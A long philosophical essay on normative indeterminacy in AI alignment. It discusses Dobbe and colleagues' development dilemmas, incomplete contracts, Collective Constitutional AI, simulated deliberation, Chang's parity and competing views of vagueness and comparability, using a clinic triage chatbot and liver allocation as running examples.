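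Dobbe and colleagues want developers to use all three kinds of feedback and to add dissent, meaning channels for people to challenge the specification itself. They also borrow the idea of parity, which holds that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. In their 2019 paper, they say they use parity to find hard choices and do not claim that it is the superior philosophical position.

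The accounts and the kinds of feedback are less closely linked than this scheme implies. A shop assistant learning which coats a customer likes only has to assume that the customer has preferences about coats, not that "warm" has an exact boundary. Epistemicism also gives preference learning little support. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, argues that we cannot know where the sharp boundaries lie, and if he is right, watching people will not reveal them. Refusal is not tied to one account either. Someone who thinks the harm of face recognition is a plain fact may also refuse it, and a value pluralist may be content with a vote.

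So the case against preference learning does not depend on whether there is a fact about how many grains make a heap. Critics of preference learning can dispute, case by case, whether there is a fact about what people want. Dobbe and colleagues also go too far in calling vagueness the ultimate source of indeterminacy. The ACLU and Amazon disagreed partly over a confidence threshold, which is a precise number rather than a vague word.

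### Four stages of one chatbot

Suppose a group of clinics wants a chatbot to answer patients' messages and decide who gets a same-day appointment. Dobbe and colleagues divide the development of such a system into four activities, which developers repeat in a cycle, and find a dilemma in each.

Sociotechnical specification means settling what the system is for, whom it serves and who will run it. This creates a dilemma between inclusion and resolution. The clinics could consult patients, nurses, receptionists, insurers and people who never go online, but each added group makes agreement harder to reach even as it makes the result more legitimate. Dobbe and colleagues suggest resolving in advance any open question that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leaving the others for those affected to interpret later. That is sensible, but sorting the questions this way already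 requires some idea of what "successfully" means.

In featurization, developers choose what the system can represent. They risk leaving out something that matters (an underfeaturized system) or including something they should not have (a misfeaturized one). If the chatbot has no data on where patients live, it will treat someone alone on a farm three hours from a hospital the same as someone next door to one. If it has that data, it may learn to use the address as a stand-in for income or race. More data would make either model more accurate, but developers could not tell from it which one to build. If the people affected cannot agree, Dobbe and colleagues want not building the system to remain an option.

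Optimization, the stage at which developers train the system and measure its performance, poses a dilemma between verification and validation. In the usual engineering sense, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what people need where they use it. (Dobbe and colleagues define the two terms the other way round.) The chatbot might pass verification by assigning 95% of test messages to the right level of urgency, then fail validation because patients discover that typing "chest pain" gets them an appointment. A team has limited time, so working to raise the test score leaves less time to find out what happens at the clinic.

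Integration brings the system into daily use, where the dilemma is between exit and voice. Patients have exit if they can refuse the chatbot without losing care, for example because the clinics keep a phone line open, and voice if they can object to how it works and somebody has to respond. If every clinic in the region adopts the same chatbot, exit largely disappears, so voice matters more. Dobbe and colleagues make the same point about social media platforms, which people now find hard to leave.

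A clinic that went through these stages would know much better where it was choosing on other people's behalf. It still wouldn't know how many patients to consult, or what to do if they disagreed. Dobbe and colleagues present the framework as a conceptual aid to deliberation, so leaving these questions open isn't a failure by their own standard, but most of the difficulty remains.

### What incomplete contracts add

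Economists and lawyers have dealt with this problem for longer. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can rarely write one. The parties cannot foresee every case, thinking and drafting cost money, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or to let a court decide. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" is incomplete, since neither side meant the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

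Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat a misspecified reward as routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models and calls complete contracts for AI systems practically infeasible.

People can work under incomplete contracts because institutions supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her path, she walks around it, though her contract does not mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay damages or lose future work, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A rule about vases would not be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. The boxes may hold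 equipment that trauma patients need urgently, or the vase may be sacred to the people waiting for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots that can "read and predict" how a community would judge an action. They distinguish this from learning preferences, because a community's norms emerge from how its members interact and do not reduce to what each member wants.

The vase is a fairly easy case, because people already disapprove of breaking other people's things, and that standard can supply the term the contract lacked. But suppose a chatbot excuses a patient from work out of caution, and the patient loses their job. There may be no custom about who should bear that loss, in which case a court that rules on it does more than report an existing custom. The parties to a contract can accept such a ruling because they knew from the start that a neutral third party would fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell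 and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need special legal institutions of this kind.

This supports Dobbe and colleagues' view that if nobody can write a complete specification, somebody needs the authority to decide the questions it leaves open. Showing that the affected people themselves must decide takes a further argument, since a judge is useful partly because they are not one of the parties.

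### Why those affected, and who they are

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* examines the most promising argument for this view. Proof that a standard was correct would justify applying it to people who reject it. Without such proof, imposing the standard on them needs another justification, which giving everyone affected a say might provide.

Its force depends on whether people can go elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, a personal assistant refuses to buy meat because that would violate its norms. The user is no more coerced than a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food, provided that another assistant or another shop is within easy reach. If everyone had to shop through that one assistant, the refusal would be coercive. The case for a public say is therefore much stronger for a chatbot that controls access to every clinic in a region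 than for one of twenty that patients can choose between. (It also means that a regulator could reduce the need for a vote by keeping several differently designed systems available.)

Dobbe and colleagues cannot use a more familiar argument for voting, which rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer for voters to find, so the argument is available only to people who think the standard already exists.

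Who counts as "the people affected" also depends on what counts as an effect, and somebody has to decide that first. Insurers and taxpayers belong on the clinics' panel if harm includes expense, but perhaps not if it means only injury. Whoever convenes the panel to define harm therefore already needs a definition. The rules of discussion raise the same difficulty, because equal votes and freedom from pressure are norms that somebody might reject. This doesn't defeat the view, since countries have widened the right to vote many times, usually through institutions that excluded the people who later gained it. But somebody still has to draw the first boundary without the panel's authority.

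It is also unclear when deliberation should stop. Dobbe and colleagues quote the planning theorists Rittel and Webber, who said that social problems are only "re-solved—over and over again", and they call deliberation both the goal of AI safety and the means to it. But a clinic that opens on Monday has to know whether an answer that departs from guidelines but endangers nobody counts towards its 5% limit. If failing to help patients counts as harm, as it did in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, then not building the chatbot may also hurt people. A rule that lets objectors block it favours whoever prefers things as they are. Courts have a better arrangement, in which a judge must decide the case by some date but people can keep arguing about the law.

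A panel makes the standard only where people have left it open. Where the accepted meaning of "harmful" already covers a case, one dissenter can be right and the rest of the panel wrong. For example, a vote cannot make it safe to recommend isotretinoin to a pregnant patient. This limit fits the definition of normative indeterminacy that Dobbe and colleagues give, but it is easy to miss in their broader claims about deliberation.

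### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried something like this with a research organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. During training, a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations asked 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to help write a new constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them.

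The voting software found two groups of people with different opinions. To stop the larger group from winning by size alone, Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so that statement would have narrowly failed. A statement with equal support in both groups needed slightly more than 85% in each.

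They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and one using Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics but behaved differently. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and it more often answered controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

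The exercise did much less to settle disagreements. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants proposed both that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the two groups, so the constitution contains neither. The method kept what nearly everyone already accepted and dropped the questions on which people most needed a decision. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* includes the objection that deep disagreement may leave only a "lowest common denominator" too thin to regulate anything, which partly happened here.

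Even the principles that passed can conflict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that being as helpful as possible to the user often conflicts with the safety rules, and that phrases such as "most worthwhile" give little guidance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model. So neither the public nor Anthropic chose a standard for those trade-offs.

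The organisers also made many decisions that shaped the result. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in a pilot. Moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275, removing duplicates and nonsense but also a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records. The cut-off of 0.723 had no democratic basis either. Huang and colleagues took the best-supported statements until they had 95, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. They say the threshold had no "true" reference point, and Anthropic published its list of judgment calls so that others could criticise them.

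Some of this is unavoidable, since any vote needs rules and somebody to run it. A greater worry for He and colleagues is that the organisers faced no check comparable to the elections and judicial review that hold lawmakers to account. The process also had no reliable way to tell a malicious proposal from an unpopular but sincere one. Participants could vote and submit statements but could not discuss them with each other, which Huang and colleagues would like to change. The exercise is therefore better evidence about polling than about the deliberation Dobbe and colleagues had in mind.

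### Predicting a decision and authorising it

If deliberation is slow and expensive, people may want to predict its outcome instead. Suppose the clinics' software predicts with 99% confidence that a panel of fifty patients would choose the stricter meaning of "harmful". Someone who thinks that standards already exist could say that the matter was only uncertain after all. On this view, the panel's verdict is an unknown quantity that the software has estimated, so the panel does not need to meet.

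The usual reply is that predicting a decision does not authorise it. A surgeon who is sure that a patient will consent still has to ask. The panel's decision gives the clinics a permission they did not have before, and it gives the patients who lose the vote a reason to go along with the result. The panel's members can also still change their minds on the day of the vote.

This reply seems right about permission, but it doesn't show that the standard was missing. As with the committee that set the 5% limit, that depends on whether every fair discussion would end the same way. If so, the prediction is good evidence of an existing standard, and the meeting would add authority but no content. If the vote depends on who speaks first, a forecaster who knows the order of speakers might predict it just as accurately, although there was no standard to find beforehand. Predictability is therefore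 compatible with both uncertainty and indeterminacy. (In the second case the forecaster also has to choose which order of speakers to simulate, and that choice decides the verdict.)

Acting on a prediction can be acceptable. The worker who walks around the vase does so, reasonably, without consulting anyone first. But she does not claim that her guess binds anyone else, and she is accountable if it is wrong.

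For now, the predictions are also poor. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave language models the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. The main model's answers differed from those of the real demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. Where the surveys showed a difference in support between two groups, the model got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

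Simulated discussion did not help much. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed their position over three rounds. In five of the six models, though, the groups ended up with nearly the same average split when the agents could not see what the others had written, which suggests that persuasion had little effect on the split. Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a real deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors in South Korea in 2017. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so better results may be possible. They suggest using such simulations to find arguments and perspectives for a real panel to consider.

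*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website meant to combine predicting people's views with getting their permission. An AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views, and then takes part in discussions while the user is away. The agents propose and rank joint statements, and the site uses the rankings to choose a winner. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has submitted, after which the site recalculates the result. Because users set up the agent and can overrule it, the agent has some claim to speak for them that a simulated citizen lacks.

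An agent may not represent its user very accurately. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes alone began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents' opinions partly reflected the language model rather than the user. Users have to notice these errors for them to be corrected, and Low and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unaware of most of the discussions their agent joins. They send each user a weekly email about one thing the agent has done, chosen for its risk of misrepresenting the user. Someone who never opens the email has agreed to have an agent but has hardly authorised each opinion it submits.

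## The view that some options are neither better, worse nor equal

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par", and Dobbe and colleagues borrowed this idea of parity from her. For example, a panel of patients may know everything about two versions of a chatbot and still find neither better than the other. Most people would call this a tie or suppose the panel had missed something, but the two versions may be on a par. If Chang is right, a standard may fail to rank two systems even when the people who hold it know it perfectly.

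### The small-improvement argument

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the allocation of donated livers as an example. Offering each liver nationwide gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the liver travels further, which costs more and can damage it. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of possible policies on historical US records and compared them on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were.

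Suppose that policy A saves 1,000 lives a year and scores 40 out of 100 for fair access between regions, while policy B saves 980 and scores 60. Officials who know all this judge that neither is better overall. Then somebody finds a version of A, called A+, that saves one further life and is otherwise the same. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, gives the general form of the argument, which runs as follows for the livers:

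1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B, because one further life does not settle the choice.
4. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B, and A+ would be better than B.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

Every step has to use "better" in the same respect, in this case how good the policy is overall. Otherwise premise 2 could be about lives and premise 3 about fairness, and the conclusion would not follow.

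Premises 1 and 3 are doubtful. One policy may be better without the officials being able to tell. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to them right now. They may find neither tastier. If they then add whipped cream to the pie, they may like it more than before and still not find it tastier than the sorbet. Chang adds that decisions require only practical certainty, a level of confidence that rises with the stakes, and that people can be practically certain that neither option is better.

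This argument is good for choices between desserts. It is weaker for policies on allocating livers, because nobody has that kind of authority over how good a public policy is, and decisions with lives at stake require very high confidence. Chang extends the conclusion from the clear cases to the others, which is reasonable, but an official could still insist that there is a right answer nobody has found.

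Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the three usual relations fail. Chang proposes that the options may instead be on a par, which she explains through the difference between them. If one option is better, the difference favours it, and if they are equal, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, there is a nonzero difference that favours neither. This would be impossible with weights, since any difference makes one thing heavier. Chang replies that values such as justice and pleasure have qualities as well as amounts, so we shouldn't assume they behave like weights.

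Parity also differs from incomparability, in which no relation holds at all. Chang argues that people choose rationally between careers or places to live, and that they could not do so if the options were beyond comparison. (In *Hard Choices* "incommensurable" means only that two things have no common unit of measurement. Wang uses it for any pair that is neither ranked nor equal, whether or not the two can be compared.)

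### Why scores and Pareto fronts miss it

Developers often combine several aims by giving each a weight and adding them up. In the liver example, the score might be the number of lives saved plus w points for each point of fairness. If w is below 1, A scores higher than B. If w is above 1, B scores higher than A. If w is exactly 1, A and B both score 1,040, but A+ scores 1,041 and beats B. The officials left both comparisons open, which no value of w can do. A more complicated formula that gives each policy one number has the same problem, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

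If a designer treated scores within five points of each other as undecided, A and A+ would be undecided too, although A+ is A with one more life saved. The designer would have to add a rule that an improvement on one aim, with no loss on the others, always makes an option better. The ranking would then no longer depend on the score alone.

A Pareto front uses no weights and contains every option for which no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. A and B can both be on it, but so can a policy that saves 400 lives and scores 61 for fairness, which almost any official would reject in favour of B. So one option on the front can be clearly better than another, and two can also be exactly equal. In another of Wang's examples, a shopper can have either three apples and four oranges, or one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles may be on the front whether the shopper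 is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

Wang acknowledges that Pareto fronts are meant to remove bad options, not to make the final choice, but objects that no later step in the usual methods distinguishes the remaining cases. Measuring a system's uncertainty does not distinguish them either, because a system can be split evenly between two actions when it lacks information, when the actions are equal, or when they are incommensurable.

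### A limit on optimisation

Goodman (2021) goes much further in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, concluding that AI cannot and should not resolve choices between options that are on a par. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. If some options are on a par, no such function can represent how people value them. This limit would apply however capable the system is.

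Goodman uses this to argue against Russell's programme of learning people's reward functions. If a person's preference forms only when they choose, there is no complete reward function for the machine to learn beforehand. As support, Goodman cites psychological research in which people gave inconsistent answers when asked about the same preference in different ways.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. One definition of fairness, equal opportunity, requires an algorithm to recommend the same share of qualified men and qualified women. Another, demographic parity, which is unrelated to Chang's parity, requires it to recommend the same share of all men and all women. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified. An algorithm that recommends exactly the qualified candidates satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. Goodman cites a proof that several such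 conditions generally conflict, and concludes that certain definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before an AI system can apply it.

The proof shows that designers have to give something up, but it doesn't show that the definitions are on a par, because two aims can conflict even when one is clearly more important. Goodman would need something like the small-improvement argument for each pair of definitions, whereas the paper relies on the observation that reasonable people still disagree about fairness. The limit also applies only to systems that must rank the options in every choice by one number, and designers can build systems that sometimes decline to rank.

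### Identifying and resolving a hard choice

Wang divides Goodman's question into two problems. The identification problem is that current AI agents cannot tell an incommensurable pair of options from an equal pair or a pair in which one option is clearly preferred. The resolution problem is that, even if they could tell the difference, they could not settle the choice as people do, by deliberating until they prefer one option.

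Wang thinks failure to identify hard choices matters most when no exact weights are correct. A group of ethicists might agree completely about which values count and also agree that no precise exchange rate between those values is right. A machine with one fixed rate would then be misaligned with all the ethicists, even though they have no disagreement to settle and no fact left to discover. Wang adds that people may distrust an agent that never treats a choice as hard, and that records of people's choices do not show whether they preferred an option or just picked one.

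As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, which ranks two options only if all the models give the same order. In the liver example, one model might set w at 0.9 and another at 1.2. The first would rank A above B and the second would rank B above A, so the system would report a hard choice. The same would happen with A+ and B, but both models would rank A+ above A, as they should. If A saved five more lives, both would rank it above B. These results match the officials' judgments.

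The ensemble resembles methods that guard against uncertainty about the right weights, but Wang points out that those methods, unlike the ensemble, assume a correct set of weights exists. Someone still has to decide which weights are permissible. If w were 1.3 instead of 1.2 in the second model, A would need seven further lives to win instead of five. Wang offers the idea as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it.

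Language models complicate the claim that no current agent can identify a hard choice, since they readily describe choices as hard. Wang replies that a language model is playing a decision-maker, not weighing the options itself. That seems irrelevant when the model is an agent whose output determines which patient gets a liver. The hospital needs the agent to stop in the cases where people would want it to. Wang doubts that training can achieve this, because few people distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. But the small-improvement test only requires people to answer ordinary questions about A, A+ and B. Their answers can rule out a tie, though they may still just be unsure which option is better.

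The resolution problem is harder, and Wang is less certain that anyone should solve it. To resolve a hard choice, an agent would have to change its own priorities, and developers have good reasons to prevent that. The agent could instead ask a person or pick at random. A random choice is fast and uses few resources, but it weakens the link between the agent and what it did, which matters for holding the agent accountable.

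### Handing hard choices to people

Chang's *Human in the Loop!* proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and leave them to people. In a passage that Wang quotes, Chang writes that the machine should "halt its processing and await human input". Chang thinks it is always permissible to toss a coin between options that are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, at least as far as the options themselves are concerned, but never between options that are on a par. This overgeneralises about uncertainty, because the robot in the off-switch game was uncertain and did better by asking than it would have by tossing a coin.

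People should be involved because their choice can change what is valuable. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said in a 2025 talk that people who face a hard choice either commit or drift. Someone who commits to a partner makes that partner the best person for them to share their life with, while someone who drifts chooses without putting themselves behind the choice. A machine might predict a commitment, but the prediction doesn't create the value. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang predicts misalignment if developers keep building systems that force an answer.

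Wang criticises Chang and Goodman for not saying clearly which kinds of AI they mean and for not dealing with large language models (Goodman wrote before ChatGPT). Wang also objects that they do not explain why machines need to recognise hard choices when people have long accepted ordinary software that cannot. Finally, they define hard choices by the reasons an agent has, but in Wang's view machines do not respond to reasons at all.

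The first two criticisms are fair, although Wang partly answers the second by noting that AI agents are more general than older software and work with less supervision. The third is weaker against Chang's proposal, because the machine only has to flag the choice for people to make, and people do respond to reasons.

A more practical difficulty is that some decisions must be made quickly. As Wang says, a self-driving car that stopped for every hard choice would be dangerous. A committee would also take too long to allocate each donated liver. But officials can take months to choose an allocation policy, which a computer can then apply to each liver in seconds. Chang's proposal therefore works much better for choosing a policy than for making each decision under it.

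*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that is trying to build such a system using simplified models. UK Research and Innovation, a government funding body, is paying for it. In the recruitment part of the project, when two candidates are on a par, the system asks the hiring committee which values matter most, and the answer shapes both the decision and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to help people with hard choices in their own lives.

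The project does not appear to have published a technical paper or any test results. That page and a notice from the Oxford Robotics Institute, *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, describe the team's plans, so there is no public evidence yet of how often the system recognises a hard choice correctly. The recruitment design also raises a question about whose commitment counts. A person who commits to a career binds themselves, but a committee that commits to creativity over experience also affects next year's applicants and perhaps next year's committee, which might reasonably have preferred experience.

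### Whether incommensurability is only vagueness

The philosopher John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022, in a book edited by Andersson and Herlitz), accepts that many choices look like the one between A and B but denies that they involve a fourth relation. Suppose B stays fixed while the number of lives A saves rises from 900 to 1,100. At 900, B is definitely better, and at 1,100, A is. Neither is definitely better over some range in between. Chang thinks that somewhere in this range A is definitely not better, not worse and not equal. Broome thinks that "better" is vague, so in this range it is indefinite which policy is better, much as it can be indefinite whether one colour is redder than another.

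Broome once used his collapsing principle in what looked like a proof that a range of definite parity cannot have borderline cases at its edge. Applied to the livers, the principle is that if B is definitely not better than A, but it is not definite that A is not better than B, then A is definitely better. Suppose there were a range where the policies were definitely on a par. Just above it, B would definitely not be better than A, and it would be borderline whether A was better than B. But by the principle, A would then be definitely better, which contradicts the case being borderline.

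Elson argues in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that the collapsing principle is either false or empty. In a counterexample that Broome now accepts, Elson would rather holiday in any large country than in any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is borderline, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome considers the example contrived and still thinks the principle may hold in common cases.

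The vagueness view does not depend on this principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the view without it, and Broome now relies more on the fact that comparisons seem to come in degrees. If every weight from 0.9 to 1.2 is an admissible reading of "better", A beats B at weights below 1 and A+ beats B at weights below 1.05, so each further life brings the policy closer to being definitely better. If A and B were definitely on a par, it is less clear what the further life would change. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive, since there may be another way to measure the progress. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) also builds a formal model that allows both vagueness and parity, so the vagueness of "better" does not by itself rule out parity.

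Chang objects that if the matter were only indeterminate, people could settle it arbitrarily, so indeterminacy would not explain why these choices are so hard. But a judge who has to apply a vague word such as "severe" should not toss a coin either. Chang could reply that tossing a coin is wrong there for other reasons, such as the parties' right to an explanation. Patients waiting for a liver have the same right, however, so our reluctance to toss a coin over their treatment is poor evidence for parity.

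### The case that options are always comparable

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue from language that if "good" applies in the same sense to two things, then one of them is at least as good as the other. They think this principle, Comparability, belongs to the same logic as the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Someone who denies that rule seems to contradict themselves. Comparability rules out parity as well as incomparability.

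One of their arguments uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which says that if x is good and y is not good, x is better than y. This principle conflicts with the liver example. If some sense of "good policy" has its cut-off between A and A+, then A+ is good and A is not. B is then either good or not good. If B is good, it is better than A, which contradicts premise 1. If B is not good, A+ is better than B, which contradicts premise 3. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments that start from this principle. A defender of parity has to reject the principle or deny that any sense of "good" has its cut-off between A and A+.

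Comparability can hold even if nobody can find out which policy is better. It is compatible with several theories of vagueness, including epistemicism and the account of admissible readings that Broome uses. Under epistemicism, there is an exact exchange rate between lives and fairness that nobody knows. Under the account Broome uses, every admissible rate ranks the two policies, but different rates may rank them differently.

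Comparability also does not apply to some wording that often appears in standards. Dorr and colleagues discuss the phrase "at least as edifying and entertaining as", which imposes two separate requirements, so it can be false of two books in both directions. For the same reason, a rule that a new policy must be "at least as safe and fair" as the old one can fail to rank two policies even if Comparability is true. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability and acknowledge that opponents may take these as more reasons to reject it.

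### Standards that trade one aim against another

The views differ about what a regulator is doing when they set an exchange rate between two aims. If the options are on a par, the regulator is making a commitment and should be able to say on whose behalf. If "better" is vague, the regulator is making the word more precise for one purpose, and several rates would have been acceptable. If an exact rate exists but is unknown, the regulator is guessing and may be wrong, though none of these authors offers a way to check.

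Whether options can be on a par also affects what a rule's wording means. If every option is better than, worse than or equal to every other, "at least as good as" and "not worse than" mean the same. If two options are on a par, each is "not worse than" the other, but neither is "at least as good as" the other. An update on a par with the current version could therefore pass a rule that requires it to be "not worse" and fail one that requires it to be "at least as good".

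Suppose the clinics' chatbot misses 10 emergencies a year and sends 1,000 patients to needless appointments. A first update misses 14 emergencies but cuts needless appointments to 400. A second misses 11 and brings needless appointments back to 1,000. Suppose also that reasonable people consider one missed emergency as bad as anywhere from 100 to 300 needless appointments. A regulator who approves any update that is "not worse" than the current version might approve both, because neither comparison has a clear answer. The clinics would then have a chatbot that misses one more emergency a year than the original, with no reduction in needless appointments.

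Broome discusses a puzzle of this form in which a person makes two choices on successive days. If the versions are on a par, each approval was correct taken alone, and the decline came from approving both. Chang's idea of commitment may help, because a regulator who approved the first update to reduce needless appointments would have a reason to reject the second. Broome thinks this solves only part of the puzzle, since the options may still be incommensurable even after we account for the commitments.

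On the other two views, at least one approval was a mistake. The first update is acceptable only if a missed emergency counts for at most 150 needless appointments, and the second only if it counts for at least 200. No single rate meets both conditions, although which approval was wrong may be unknown or indefinite. On any of the views, the regulator could have prevented the decline by also comparing the second update with the original chatbot.

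## The view that several standards are admissible at once

On the last of the four views, the regulator should keep every rate in the range of 100 to 300 needless appointments for each missed emergency and assert only what is true at all of them, rather than treat a single rate, such as 200, as correct. The regulator should then call an update that misses two more emergencies a year but prevents 700 needless appointments better than the current chatbot, because it is better at any rate below 350. If the update prevented only 500, it would be better at rates below 250 and worse at rates above, so the regulator should call it neither better nor worse.

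### "Safe" as a vague word

Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism. Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, introduces it with an invented word, "nice". A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 open, and each could be settled either way without contradicting it. Fine counts every reading that settles all three as admissible. A vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither.

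The 5% limit on harmful answers illustrates this, because "harmful" can mean either dangerous or contrary to guidelines. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous and 4% depart from guidelines, it meets the limit on both readings and is determinately safe. At 6% and 12%, it fails on both and is determinately unsafe. The chatbot in the first example, at 2% and 9%, is borderline because it meets the limit only on the first reading.

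Fine shows why "borderline" cannot be treated as a third grade between safe and unsafe. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red and is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes the blob both. Each sentence joins two borderline claims, so knowing that the parts are borderline does not determine whether the whole sentence is borderline or false. Fine calls these links between borderline claims penumbral connections. They matter to a regulator because they rule out inconsistent verdicts. If two companies' chatbots each score 2% on one reading of "harmful" and 9% on the other, both may be borderline, but "the first is safe and the second is not" is false on either reading.

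The approach has the odd consequence that "either this chatbot is safe or it is not" is true on every reading, though neither half is true by itself. Fine compares this to ambiguity: "either John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" refers to money or a river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the standard objection that logicians usually want to know what an ambiguous sentence means before they call it true. The entry also notes that a supervaluationist will say there is a last day of childhood, since every way of making "child" precise gives it one, but deny that "child" really has a sharp boundary, which critics find evasive.

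### Three designs and two standards

Suppose two standards are admissible and score three designs as follows. The last three columns give the results of three rules that decision theorists use when they have a set of probabilities instead of just one.

| Design | Standard 1 | Standard 2 | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| B | 0 | 10 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
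| C | 6 | 6 | Keep | Drop, unless mixtures count | Choose |

Maximality rules out a design only if some other design beats it on every standard. Design A beats design C only on standard 1, and design B beats C only on standard 2, so none of the three is ruled out.

E-admissibility keeps a design only if it is best on at least one standard, so it rules out C, which is second on both. This is because "Some design is better than C" is true on both standards, although no particular design is better than C on both, a pattern that critics of supervaluationism dislike. A supervaluationist therefore has to say that C is determinately not the best. Maximality would still keep C, because no single design is better than it on both standards.

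C can be best if mixtures of the two standards are also admissible. Give standard 1 a weight of w and standard 2 a weight of 1 − w. A then scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C always scores 6, so C is best whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6. At equal weights, for example, A and B score 5 each. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example of a compromise that is never best, even with mixtures. It corresponds to lowering C's score to 4 under both standards. At any weight, either A or B then scores at least 5, but C still survives maximality.

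Whether mixtures are admissible depends on where the standards came from. In the example of missed emergencies, every rate between 100 and 300 is already admissible, so any mixture of those rates is too. In Goodman's hiring example, a half-and-half blend of equal opportunity and demographic parity might be a definition of fairness that nobody holds. Whether mixtures of probabilities are admissible is also contested. Schervish and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has definite values for outcomes, partly because mixing probabilities is then uncontroversial.

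Maximin means choosing the design with the best worst score. C's worst score is 6 and the others' is 0, so C wins. The opposite rule, maximax, goes by the best score and would choose A or B. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares both with the other rules on a numerical example. Maximin gives the clearest advice of the three rules but needs the most information, because it compares points on one standard with points on another. Suppose a fourth design, D, scores 4 and 9. C wins under maximin because its worst score is 6 and D's is 4. If standard 1 awarded twice as many points for everything, C would score 12 and 6, D would score 8 and 9, and D would win, even though each standard would still rank the designs in the same order. Maximality avoids this problem because it uses only the order in which each standard ranks the designs.

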